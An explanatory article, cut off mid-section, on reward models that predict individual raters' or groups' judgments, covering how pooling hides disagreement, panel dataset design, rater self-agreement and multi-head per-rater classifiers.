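# Per-rater and group-conditioned reward models learned from panel judgments

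## Why panel judgments are modelled rater by rater

Per-rater and group-conditioned reward models are machine-learning models that predict how a particular person, or the members of a particular group, would judge a text. Developers of chatbots and content-moderation systems recruit people to mark comments as toxic or harmless, or to say which of two chatbot answers is better, and then train a model to imitate their judgments. Usually they merge everyone's judgments first and train a single model on the result. The per-rater approach instead learns a predictor for each person and delays the merging until someone can choose how to do it.

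Here, a rater is a person whose judgments are in the data (also called an annotator, labeler or user). A panel is a set of raters recruited to judge the same kind of case, often to represent a population. A pooled model learns from all the raters' judgments together, without a record of who made each one.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. Nobody writes the scoring rule by hand because, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out, people are much better at recognising a good answer than at specifying one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of shaping a chatbot's behaviour, further training then makes high-scoring responses more likely, so any distortion in the reward model passes into the chatbot.

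The raw material is mostly comparisons: a rater sees answers A and B and picks one. To turn picks into numbers, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring A to B is the logistic function of A's reward minus B's:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

A wins 50% of the time when the gap is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 90% when it is 2.2. Conversely, a win rate of $p$ implies a gap of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that adding the same constant to every reward changes none of the predicted choices, so only the gaps are meaningful.

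To build a reward model, a developer adds a small layer to a language model that outputs one number, a score $r$. For each comparison, the training loss is $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$, which shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's. Minimising the average loss over the dataset finds the rewards that make the observed choices most probable.

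The formula allows for inconsistency, since a rater who finds two answers about equally good will sometimes pick one and sometimes the other. But when the same formula has to cover many people at once, it cannot distinguish a second rater with different values from the first rater being inconsistent.

### What majority voting and pooling throw away

Developers lose the record of disagreement between raters in two ways. With majority voting, they collect several judgments per case and keep only the most common one. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the standard choice for reward models. With pooling, developers keep every judgment but remove the raters' names.

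Majority voting can also create contradictory labels. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) describe two sentences in a hate-speech dataset that contain the same phrase but are labelled by different sets of raters. Most raters in the first set find the phrase offensive, while most in the second do not. The majority labels therefore conflict, and a model trained on them has to treat the conflict as noise, even though every rater may have been perfectly consistent. Training on all the individual labels doesn't fully solve the problem, because a single model still minimises its error by predicting the opinion of the largest group, as Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) observe in *Jury Learning*.

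The loss from merging labels is easy to miss because the usual test also uses merged labels. Gordon and colleagues cite a comment-toxicity task on which a classifier scored 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Its score fell to 0.73 when the test properly accounted for labels from outside the majority.

Zhang and colleagues examined the individual judgments behind two public datasets of chat preferences. Raters disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt, so mistakes explain only a minority. Much of this disagreement reflects taste rather than moral conviction, which limits how far the figures apply to value-laden cases. However, some of the disagreements were about whether or how a chatbot should refuse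 a request.

### A panel split sixty to forty

Suppose 100 panelists compare answers A and B. Sixty of them prefer A with probability 0.9, and forty prefer A with probability 0.1. The pooled rate for A, and the reward gap that a pooled Bradley-Terry model assigns, are

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58, \qquad \ln\frac{0.58}{0.42} \approx 0.32.$$

The individual gaps are $\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 2.20$ for the sixty and $-2.20$ for the forty. The pooled gap of 0.32 therefore implies almost no preference between the answers, although all 100 people have a strong preference. It also differs from the average of their gaps, which is $0.6 \times 2.20 - 0.4 \times 2.20 = 0.44$.

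The pooled model predicts individual judgments poorly. Its best guess for every panelist is A, which is right 58% of the time, whereas a model given each panelist's camp would be right 90% of the time. More data of the same kind cannot close this gap, because a panel of 100 people who all lean very slightly towards A would produce the same 0.58. Halpern and colleagues review formal results showing that, with one comparison per rater, a population in which everyone is indifferent looks identical to one split evenly between strong opposing views. To tell them apart, a researcher needs more than one judgment linked to the same rater.

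Real reward models often make the opposite error and score one answer well above the other when raters are split, which hides the disagreement just as a near-tie would. If all 100 panelists vote and the developer keeps only the winner, A wins almost every time and the model learns that A is plainly better. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model trained on HelpSteer2's merged 1-to-5 helpfulness scores. The average predicted gap between answers was 1.57 where raters agreed on the better one, 1.34 where they held strong and opposite preferences, and 0.86 where most called a tie. Models trained on every individual label still favoured one answer about as firmly on contested pairs as on uncontested ones. The 0.32 gap assumes a model that can set each gap freely, which a neural network scoring thousands of pairs with shared parameters cannot do.

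### Pooling as an unannounced voting rule

With only two answers, pooling at least sides with whichever one wins more of the comparisons. With three or more, it does something less obvious. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat the rater's identity as "hidden context", meaning information that affects the judgment but never reaches the model. They proved that pooled preference learning then aggregates by Borda count, an old voting rule. The Borda count of an answer is its average chance of winning against the alternatives:

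$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a, b)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of answers and $p(a,b)$ is the share of judgments that favour $a$ over $b$. The theorem is that the pooled model gives $a$ a higher reward than $b$ exactly when $a$ has the higher Borda count.

Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the proof. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate must equal its observed average win rate, since otherwise a small change to its reward would improve the fit. The observed average is the Borda count, and the predicted average rises with the reward, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count. The result assumes unlimited data, comparison pairs drawn at random and a separate free score for every answer, so a real reward model follows it only approximately.

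In a hypothetical panel, sixty raters rank three answers A, B, C and forty rank them B, C, A, and everyone chooses consistently.

| Answer | Share preferring it to A | to B | to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

A majority prefers A to each rival, yet B gets the highest reward. Removing C, which nobody ranks first, gives A the highest reward instead. A also gets the highest reward if the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before fitting. That step looks like data cleaning, but it changes the outcome by replacing the Borda rule with Copeland's, which counts pairwise majorities won.

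Borda count is a reasonable rule that many people would choose deliberately, since it favours widely acceptable answers over those that a narrow majority loves. The problem with pooling is that it applies this rule without anyone having chosen it. The raters don't know which rule is being used, the developer may not either, and once the raters' names are removed, nobody can recount the judgments under a different rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that Borda count can reward misreporting. In the example, the sixty raters could make A win by pretending to like B less than C.

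Their other illustration is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from the information and 20% gain 10, the average user gains 1.2 units. But only 20% of comparisons favour including the information, so the pooled model learns to leave it out. Keeping rater identities would show who is losing but not how much, because comparisons don't measure benefit in a unit common to all raters.

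### Three units of modelling

A builder who wants to keep the disagreement must decide what the model receives besides the prompt $x$ and the response $y$.

The most specific option is to model each rater individually, with a reward $r_i(x, y)$ for each person $i$ in the data. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues did the equivalent for hate-speech labels, using a network with layers shared by all raters followed by a separate output layer for each of 18 raters. Gordon and colleagues, whose jury learning method forms virtual juries from modelled raters, chose individuals over groups to avoid implying that all members of a group agree. The drawback is that this kind of model can't predict the judgments of a person who isn't in the data.

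A reward model can be conditioned on a declared group, written $r_g(x, y)$, where $g$ is something people state about themselves, such as a country or an age band. It can then make predictions for people whose judgments it has never seen, but it makes the same prediction for everybody who shares the attributes. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in predicting disagreement, where one team added raters' age, gender, nationality and similar details to a text classifier. Nationality and ethnicity helped most. Demographics are still a limited guide to individual judgments. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Hwang and colleagues in which people with the same basic demographics agreed with one another at a level of only about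 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Raters don't have to declare a latent type, because the model infers it from choices they have already made. The reward is $r(x, y, z)$, where $z$ is a short list of numbers representing the rater's type. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of users who want detailed answers and users who want brief ones. A pooled model rates the two styles as equally likely to please, but a few comparisons from one user are enough to tell which that user prefers. The evidence needed in general depends on the assumptions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the types and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Halpern and colleagues cite results in which two comparisons per rater suffice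 under mild structural conditions.

### Answer distributions and personas

Some models predict how a panel's scores will be distributed without predicting each rater's score. The LeWiDi competition set these as separate tasks, and one of its items shows the difference. Four raters scored how closely "Have you seen an alien craft?" paraphrases "Have you ever seen an alien?", on a scale from −5 to 5, and gave −1, −3, 5 and 4. A perfect distribution puts a quarter of the probability on each of those scores. If two of the raters had swapped scores, that distribution would still be perfect, but a per-rater prediction that matched the original scores would be wrong.

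The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose also produces a distribution, a spread of possible rewards for each answer. This helps flag contested cases, but as Poddar and colleagues object, it cannot give the reward for a particular user. Nor can anyone use it to work out what would happen if women, say, held half the seats on a jury. It is easy to turn per-rater predictions into a distribution, and two of the LeWiDi teams did so simply by adding them up.

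In persona prompting, a researcher describes a person to a general-purpose language model ("a 45-year-old woman living in a city") and asks how that person would answer, without training the model on her judgments. Fröhling and colleagues review the evidence and find it mixed. One study they cover found that persona attributes usually explain less than 10% of the variance in people's labels.

Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, tested personas on 500 members of a long-running Dutch survey panel. On the panel's core questionnaires, GPT 5.4 matched a respondent's answer 47.8% of the time with no personal information. Thirty-four background facts raised this to 50.7%, and adding a summary of the person's earlier answers, plus the most relevant of those answers, raised it to 53.1%. The background facts improved the overall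 distribution of answers much more, reducing its distance from the human distribution from 0.530 to 0.375. A persona can therefore improve estimates of how a population's answers are distributed while barely improving predictions of an individual's answers. These percentages are for survey answers and may not carry over to judgments of texts.

### From judgments to a verdict

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, argues for making the aggregation explicit, so that people can audit, debate and adjust it. Before any vote, a builder has to collect judgments with the raters' identities attached and enough overlap between raters to compare them. If the judgments are labels, such as toxic or not toxic, the builder then predicts the label each rater would give. If they are comparisons, the builder can infer a latent profile from each rater's choices, or model each rater's reward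 as a weighted sum of a few shared reward functions. Where the data identify only groups, the builder adapts a preference model to each group instead.

The builder then tests the model on cases it has not seen and, separately, on raters it has not seen. It makes sense only after these tests to decide who sits on the virtual jury and in what proportions, and to pick the voting rule that combines the jurors' scores or rankings into one outcome. That outcome can classify a comment, select a chatbot's answer or serve as a training reward. The builder also has to settle which decisions the modelled raters may make in place of the real ones, and which should go back to the people themselves.

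## Collecting judgments from which each rater can be modelled

A developer who can pay for about 36,000 judgments could have 104 people each judge the same 350 cases, or 1,800 people each judge 20 cases from a much larger pool. The 104 raters would be easier to model individually but may not represent anyone else. The 1,800 would cover a population better, but the developer would have little evidence of what each of them thinks.

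### Raters, cases and overlap

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, chose the 104-rater plan. In DICES-350, the smaller of their two sets, every rater judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people try to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. At the median pace of two minutes per conversation, this takes each rater nearly 12 hours, but it lets a researcher compare any two raters on all 350 conversations.

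Raters in the toxicity dataset used for jury learning have very few comments in common. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked 17,280 US residents to rate 20 comments apiece, drawn from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The task took a median of 13 minutes. The pool held 107,620 comments, so two people given 20 at random had about a 1-in-270 chance of sharing any. With so little overlap, it is hard to tell a lenient rater from one who happened to get mild comments, and a model can do so only by treating similar comments as comparable.

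Kumar and colleagues chose five raters per comment after a pilot in which ten people rated each of 200 comments. They counted how many ratings it took for the share of "toxic" verdicts to come within 10% of its final value. Two ratings were enough for 37% of comments, and five were enough for 78%. This is a good way to decide how many raters to average, but it doesn't measure how many judgments it takes to learn one person's views.

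*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) introduces PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts, so raters overlap only by chance, as when seven religious and seven irreligious participants all asked roughly whether God exists. Other designs mix shared and unshared cases. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset that combines raters' own prompts with preset ones. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts.

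The data also needs to include items that raters disagree about. In another pilot, Kumar and colleagues found 90% agreement on the comments that an existing classifier scored as least toxic, but about 65% on many of those it scored in the middle of the range. They therefore drew more of the comments for the final set from the middle.

When raters choose between chatbot answers, the answers must differ from one another. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes a test of this with a simulated rater, a language model that chose answers according to a value orientation such as traditional or secular. When the candidate answers were independent samples from ordinary chatbots, models fine-tuned on the rater's choices barely shifted towards the chosen values. When a prompt told the chatbot to produce contrasting candidates, the fine-tuned models beat the original in about 70–90%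 of comparisons. The experiment shows that contrast makes values learnable, but because the same simulated rater made the choices and graded the results, it does not show how well the method works for real people.

### How existing datasets divide their judgments

The table adds several datasets to these. Reddit TL;DR contains pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Its figures come from Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), who dropped raters with fewer than 50 judgments in *One Adapts to Any*. The four LeWiDi-2025 datasets cover sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference (whether one sentence follows from another). Leonardelli and colleagues give the totals for these four. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) describes a dataset in which raters chose which of two actions was preferable in a scenario. Xu, Leandro and colleagues (2026), in *Rushes*, recorded players' choices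 in AI-generated story games.

| Dataset | Raters | Cases | Judgments per rater | Kind of judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity set | 17,280 | 107,620 comments | 20 or more | Toxicity on a five-point scale |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 8,011 conversations | median 19 sets of answers | Score of 1–100 for each answer |
| DICES-350 | 123 (104 kept) | 350 conversations | 350 | Safe, unsafe or unsure, from 16 questions |
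| DICES-990 | 173 (160 kept) | 990 conversations | about 420 | The same, from 24 questions |
| Reddit TL;DR | 40 after filtering | up to 150,000 pairs | about 3,750 | Better of two summaries |
| LeWiDi: sarcasm | 872 | 7,036 exchanges | about 37 | Sarcasm from 1 to 6 |
| LeWiDi: irony | 506 | 18,778 exchanges | about 186 | Ironic or not |
| LeWiDi: paraphrase | 4 | 500 question pairs | 500 | Similarity from −5 to 5 |
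| LeWiDi: inference | 4 | 500 sentence pairs | about 480 | One or more of three labels |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 choices | median 67 | Best of four answers |
| Preferable actions | 550 | about 2,300 scenarios | about 42 | One of two actions, or neutral |
| Rushes | 8,167 | 44,226 choices | about 5 | Next step in a story |

The number of judgments per rater ranges from about 5 to 3,750, and no dataset here has both thousands of raters and thousands of judgments from each. The raters with the most judgments were comparing summaries, so their judgments are the least useful for value-laden questions. Cai and colleagues trained on only 100 or 150 pairs per rater from Reddit TL;DR, to imitate the limited feedback a real user would give.

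Between the extremes, a few dozen judgments per rater is common. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, combined DICES-350 with four datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness and sentiment. Each of the four had between 261 and 1,481 raters, who gave roughly 40 to 50 judgments each. Some raters can have far fewer judgments than the average, however. In the irony dataset, Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, count between 10 and 147 training judgments per rater.

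Randomly sampling comparisons to shrink a dataset can also ruin a good design, because it may leave many raters with only one or two comparisons. To avoid this with MultiPref's 10,461 comparisons, *ResponseRank* (2025) describes adding raters to the sample, each with all of their comparisons, until it is large enough.

### Scores, choices and reasons

PRISM participants rated each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored a number from 1 to 100 but hid it so that participants would not anchor on earlier scores. Kirk and colleagues preferred scores because they express how strongly someone prefers an answer, and because researchers can turn scores into rankings but not rankings into scores. Four different scores give six ordered pairs. Choosing a favourite out of four, as in Community Alignment, gives only three pairs. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026)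 points out that this leaves the order of the three rejected answers unknown.

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is more demanding than choosing between two answers, which adds noise within each rater, and that scores are harder to compare between raters, since one person's 70 may be another's 50. Choosing avoids the second problem because a rater's habits with the scale affect both answers equally. MultiPref is a compromise in which raters choose an answer and then mark the preference as clear or slight.

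A written reason can show why two people chose the same answer. Community Alignment includes written reasons for 44% of its choices, whereas PRISM participants commented once per conversation, in 29 words on average. Sorensen and Choi gave their model the raters' explanations along with the raters' labels, on the theory that a person's reasoning helps predict their next judgment. They did not test how much the explanations contributed on their own.

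Explanations can also expose mistakes. Leonardelli and colleagues report that the four raters in the inference dataset first gave labels with reasons and later judged whether each label and its reason were valid. A label that no rater accepts on review is probably an error, while one with a defensible reason is a real difference of interpretation.

### Asking the same question twice

If two raters disagree once, we can't tell whether they hold different views or one of them clicked carelessly. Aroyo and colleagues list this as an open problem for DICES, even though it has about a hundred raters per conversation. The standard remedy, called test-retest, is to give a rater some of the same cases again after a delay. Raters with settled views will mostly repeat their answers, unlike those who are guessing.

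Researchers seldom ask raters to judge the same item twice. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported test-retest reliability. *Consistency is Key* (2023) argues that measuring it should be routine, both as a quality check and as a clue to why raters disagree. Repeats take time and money, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) notes that longer sessions make raters more careless and tired, which can lower the consistency that the repeats measure.

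Memory has the opposite effect, because someone who recognises a case may repeat their earlier answer. Reordering the material helps prevent this. Test-retest checks also miss a careless rater who always presses the same button, because their answers are perfectly consistent. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 DICES-350 raters for signs of carelessness such as unusual speed or identical labels throughout, although a rater who sincerely found every conversation safe would also have looked suspicious.

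### How self-agreement limits accuracy

Suppose a rater labels 100 comments as toxic or harmless, labels them again two weeks later, and gives 82 of them the same label as before. How accurately could a perfect model of this rater predict a single label?

Let $q$ be the chance that the rater gives his or her usual answer to a comment, and suppose that $q$ is the same for every comment and that the two attempts are independent. The labels match if both are the usual answer or both are the unusual one, so the self-agreement rate is

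$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}.$$

When $a = 0.82$, $q$ is 0.9, so a model can be right at most 90% of the time, by always predicting the usual answer. The sixty-to-forty panel has the same limit.

The ceiling is lower if the inconsistency is concentrated in some of the comments. Suppose the rater is certain about 64 comments and answers at random on the other 36. Half of the random answers match when the rater repeats the task, so self-agreement is again $64 + 18 = 82$. But the model can match the rater on only the 64 comments and half of the other 36, so the ceiling is 82%. In general, for two-way judgments, the ceiling lies between $a$ and the value of $q$ from the formula. Asking three or more times narrows this range by showing which comments the rater answers inconsistently.

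If a pooled model predicts this rater's labels 70% of the time and a per-rater model 80%, the per-rater model has made at least half of the improvement possible under the ceiling. The ceiling applies to predicting a single answer, so a model may predict the rater's usual view better than its score suggests. Testing it against the majority of several repeated answers would show this.

The same arithmetic separates noise from real disagreement between two people. Take two raters who each have $q = 0.9$ on every comment. If they always had the same usual answer, they would still agree only 82% of the time. If they had opposite usual answers, they would agree 18% of the time, by accident. Suppose they actually agree on 66%. Writing $d$ for the share of comments on which their usual answers differ,

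$$0.82\,(1-d) + 0.18\,d = 0.66, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = 0.25.$$

They disagree on 34% of comments, but their settled views differ on only 25%.

### Measured self-agreement

The most detailed measurements concern moral choices. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants had up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the 60 cases came up in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. For each repeated case, the researchers calculated the share of a participant's choices that went to the patient he or she chose more often. This share estimates $q$ directly, and so gives the ceiling. The estimate is slightly too high because even random choices will favour one patient by luck.

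In the larger of two studies, with 52 participants, average consistency was 99.0–99.6% on three easy cases and 85.8–87.9% on three controversial ones. On the controversial cases, individuals ranged from 50%, no better than a coin flip, to 100%. Only five participants never changed an answer on a repeated case. A model of these participants could therefore be almost perfect on the easy cases, where everyone agrees anyway, but would be wrong about one time in eight on the controversial cases, where per-rater modelling is most useful.

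Participants' inconsistent answers don't seem to come from carelessness. They took longer when they went against their usual choice, for instance 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 on one case. They were also less consistent when the priorities implied by their other choices favoured the two patients almost equally, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

Boerstler and colleagues then trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, decision-tree models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average. Models of different people, each trained on all of one person's sessions, agreed on 73.4%. When a fixed rule generated every answer, the session models agreed on only 88.6%. So 60 cases are too few to model even a perfectly consistent rater accurately, and a model trained on a single session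 may misrepresent someone whose views are stable.

Results for other kinds of judgment vary widely. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters used a five-point scale to score how similar two chatbot answers were, and every repeated score was within one point of the original. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran warn in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (2023) that people's judgments of hate speech are rarely consistent over time.

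*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that when two raters scored the subjectivity of 250 texts a second time, their new scores correlated only moderately with their own old ones. The two raters' new scores correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.678. Random error would not produce this pattern, so the raters had probably changed how they understood the task. Low self-agreement can therefore mean that a rater has changed, in which case the newer judgments may deserve more weight.

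### Recording who the raters are

Users can reserve seats on a virtual jury for a group only if the data show which raters belong to it. Gordon and colleagues say this is the only extra requirement of jury learning, and suggest a short survey when a rater starts work. Their interface also blocks reservations for a group with too few raters to fill the jury repeatedly with different people. DICES-350 records gender, age group and race or ethnicity, so users can't reserve seats by religion or politics with it. Combining datasets limits the choice further, to the attributes they all share. Orlikowski and colleagues found only four across their five datasets: age, gender, race and education.

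The usual demographic questions may also miss traits that matter for the task. Kumar and colleagues asked raters about experiences of harassment, and these correlated with toxicity ratings, as did identifying as LGBTQ+. Small groups need deliberate recruitment. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity, but after they removed unreliable raters, the pool had 49 people from Generation Z and only 27 from Generation X or older.

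Fixed categories misdescribe some people. Aroyo and colleagues say they simplified their categories to make recruitment and analysis easier, and "multiracial" in DICES-350 covers 13 people who may have little in common. Kirk and colleagues let participants describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words, because no preset list would work across 75 countries of birth, and then sorted the descriptions into broader categories for statistics. This sorting can also misdescribe people, but later users can redo it if they have the original words. Gordon and colleagues suggest reading free-text descriptions to pick individual jurors by hand.

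### Protecting the raters

Per-rater modelling needs a long record of one person's opinions attached to a personal profile, which privacy practice would normally discourage. A developer can replace each rater's name with a code but must keep that rater's judgments linked, because otherwise the model could not learn how that rater judges. PRISM participants discussed abortion, religion and the Israel–Palestine conflict, and their profiles include age, marital status, education and countries of birth and residence. Those details together could identify someone from a country with few participants. The risk is greater still in two of the LeWiDi datasets, which had panels of four and list each rater's age, gender, nationality and education.

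Kirk and colleagues obtained informed consent, gave participants pseudonymous codes, asked them to leave names and addresses out of their self-descriptions, and checked the text for personal information. Their terms of use forbid anyone to re-identify participants, but they concede that privacy risks remain, and the ban depends on users obeying it. In the toxicity survey and DICES, raters could decline to answer any demographic question. This protects their privacy, but a rater who withholds an attribute cannot fill a panel seat defined by it.

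Broad categories make raters harder to identify but are more likely to misdescribe them, so a developer cannot fully solve both problems. The developer can partly address this by deciding early which groups a jury might need and asking only about those. It can also keep the raters' own words private and publish only the broader categories, but then outsiders cannot check how it assigned raters to those categories.

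## Predicting the label each rater would give

Suppose 18 people have labelled 27,665 posts as hate speech or not, but only about three of them read each post. To fill in the missing labels, a per-rater model needs a record of how each rater judges. Researchers have stored that record as a small output layer for each rater, a learned list of numbers for each rater, or a list of the rater's past judgments in a language model's prompt.

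The sizes below assume a two-way label and a text model that represents each text as 768 numbers.

| Design | Kept for each rater | Cost of adding a rater |
|---|---|---|
| Output head | 1,538 numbers | A new layer, which learns only from that rater's labels |
| Learned vector | 768 numbers | A new vector, used with layers that all raters share |
| Judgments in the prompt | The judgments themselves | No training, but a long prompt for every prediction |

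### One output head per rater

The multi-head design starts with a text encoder, a pretrained language model such as BERT that converts a text $x_i$ into a list of numbers $h_i$. All raters share the encoder. Each rater $j$ also has an output head, a single layer that converts $h_i$ into a probability for each label:

$$p^{(j)}(y \mid x_i) = \text{softmax}(W_j h_i + b_j)$$

Softmax rescales the head's raw scores so that they are positive and add up to 1, and $W_j$ and $b_j$ are the numbers that belong to rater $j$. Most labels are missing, so the training loss covers only those that exist:

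$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \sum_{j \in A_i} \log p^{(j)}(y_{ij} \mid x_i)$$

Here $A_i$ is the set of raters who judged text $i$, and $y_{ij}$ is the label that rater $j$ gave it. Each label adjusts one head and the shared encoder, so texts that only other people have read also improve the predictions for a rater, through the encoder.

In their survey *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) trace the idea of treating each rater as a separate task back to 2013. Later researchers usually compare against the version by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, who tested three variants. The ensemble trains a separate copy of BERT for each rater. The multi-label model has one encoder and one output layer, with a yes-or-no output per rater. The multi-task model has one encoder and a separate head per rater, as in the formula above.

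The hate-speech labels came from 18 people who rated posts on the social network Gab. The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged posts that the raters labeled hateful) and recall (the share of hateful posts that the model flags).

| Model | F1, majority label | F1, individual labels | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 57.3 | – | 20.5 |
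| Ensemble | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 |
| Multi-label | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 |
| Multi-task | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 |

The multi-task model recovered the majority label better than a model trained on majority labels, and took barely longer to train. The ensemble did worst because each copy of BERT was trained on only one rater's labels. For yes-or-no labels, the multi-label and multi-task models can produce the same predictions, since a softmax over two outputs depends only on the difference between them. The gap between the two models therefore probably comes from differences in training rather than design.

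The other six tasks asked whether Reddit comments expressed anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise, and had 82 raters. The multi-task model beat majority training on only two emotions, by less than the variation between training runs. Twenty-nine of the raters had fewer than 1,000 training labels, and some had never marked a given emotion as present, so their heads had no positive examples of it to learn from. Only 1.6% of labels marked fear as present, so 1,000 labels from one rater would contain about 16 examples of it. When the researchers dropped those 29 raters, the multi-task model led on four emotions, though the ranges still overlapped. Of the seven tasks, hate speech was the only one where it was clearly better at predicting the majority label.

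### Disagreement between heads as a warning

A multi-head model also shows when a verdict is contested. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues measured this by the variance of the predicted labels. If $n_1$ heads predict hate speech and $n_0$ do not, the variance is

$$\frac{n_1 n_0}{(n_1 + n_0)^2}$$

which runs from 0, when all the heads agree, to 0.25, when they split evenly. A 7–11 split among 18 heads gives 0.24. On the hate-speech task, the variance averaged 0.049 when the model got the majority label right and 0.170 when it got it wrong. A moderation team could therefore send high-variance posts to a human moderator. The pattern was less helpful for posts that the raters considered hateful, where the average was about 0.14 whether the model caught them or missed them.

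On every task except joy, this variance tracked the raters' actual disagreement more closely than two standard measures of a single model's confidence did. However, a model trained directly on the amount of disagreement, without per-rater heads, did about as well on hate speech, so a developer who only wants to flag contested posts doesn't need to model individual raters.

### What happens to raters with few labels

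Many panels, like the emotion dataset, mix prolific and occasional raters. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2023) tested the multi-task model on 819 people who judged whether tweets were offensive. These raters gave an average of 60 labels each, with a standard deviation of 131. The researchers used macro F1, which averages the F1 for each label so that rare labels count as much as common ones.

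The multi-task model scored 74.2 on all judgments pooled, compared with 72.0 for a model that predicted the majority label for everyone. When the researchers scored each rater separately and averaged the results, the majority model did better, with 66.8 against 61.9. The heads helped with prolific raters, but for many occasional raters they did worse than the majority model.

### One head per cluster of raters

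Raters with few labels can share a head with raters who judge similarly. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) groups raters by their agreement, without using demographics. For each pair of raters, it calculates Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, on the texts that both have labelled. K-means clustering then groups the raters, using 1 minus kappa as the distance between each pair. The number of groups equals the smallest number of labels that any text has, usually three. Each group's majority vote on a text becomes the group's label, and the model has one head per group.

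In a dataset of sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin, this sorted 11 raters into groups of three, three and five. One rater had given 7,982 labels and another only 676, so separate heads for each rater would have had very unequal amounts of training data. But the method needs raters who labeled the same texts, so it cannot be used on the toxicity dataset of 17,280 raters.

Belay and colleagues tested 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. Clustering raters made a difference only in the 15 datasets that had more raters in total than labels per text. One head per cluster beat one head per rater on 11 of those 15, and the average macro F1 across the 15 rose from 57.2 to 64.1. Three sentiment datasets account for most of that rise, and the average gain on the other 12 was about 1.5 points.

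On the Nigerian Pidgin and Mozambican Portuguese sentiment datasets, the models trained on majority votes scored 23.5 and 26.5, almost exactly what a model would score by always giving the most common label. They had apparently failed to learn the task, so beating them is only weak evidence that clustering helps.

All these scores measure how well the combined verdict matches the majority label. A virtual jury would need each cluster's head to predict its members' individual labels, which the scores don't show. If the rest of a cluster regularly outvotes a rater, the head fails to capture that rater's judgments, as a pooled model does, only on a smaller scale.

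### A learned vector per rater

Instead of a separate layer, a model can give each rater a vector, a list of numbers that it learns during training, and pass every rater's predictions through the same final layer. Mokhberian and colleagues call their version AART. It adds the rater's vector $f(a_j)$ to the text's vector $e(x_i)$:

$$g(x_i, a_j) = e(x_i) + f(a_j)$$

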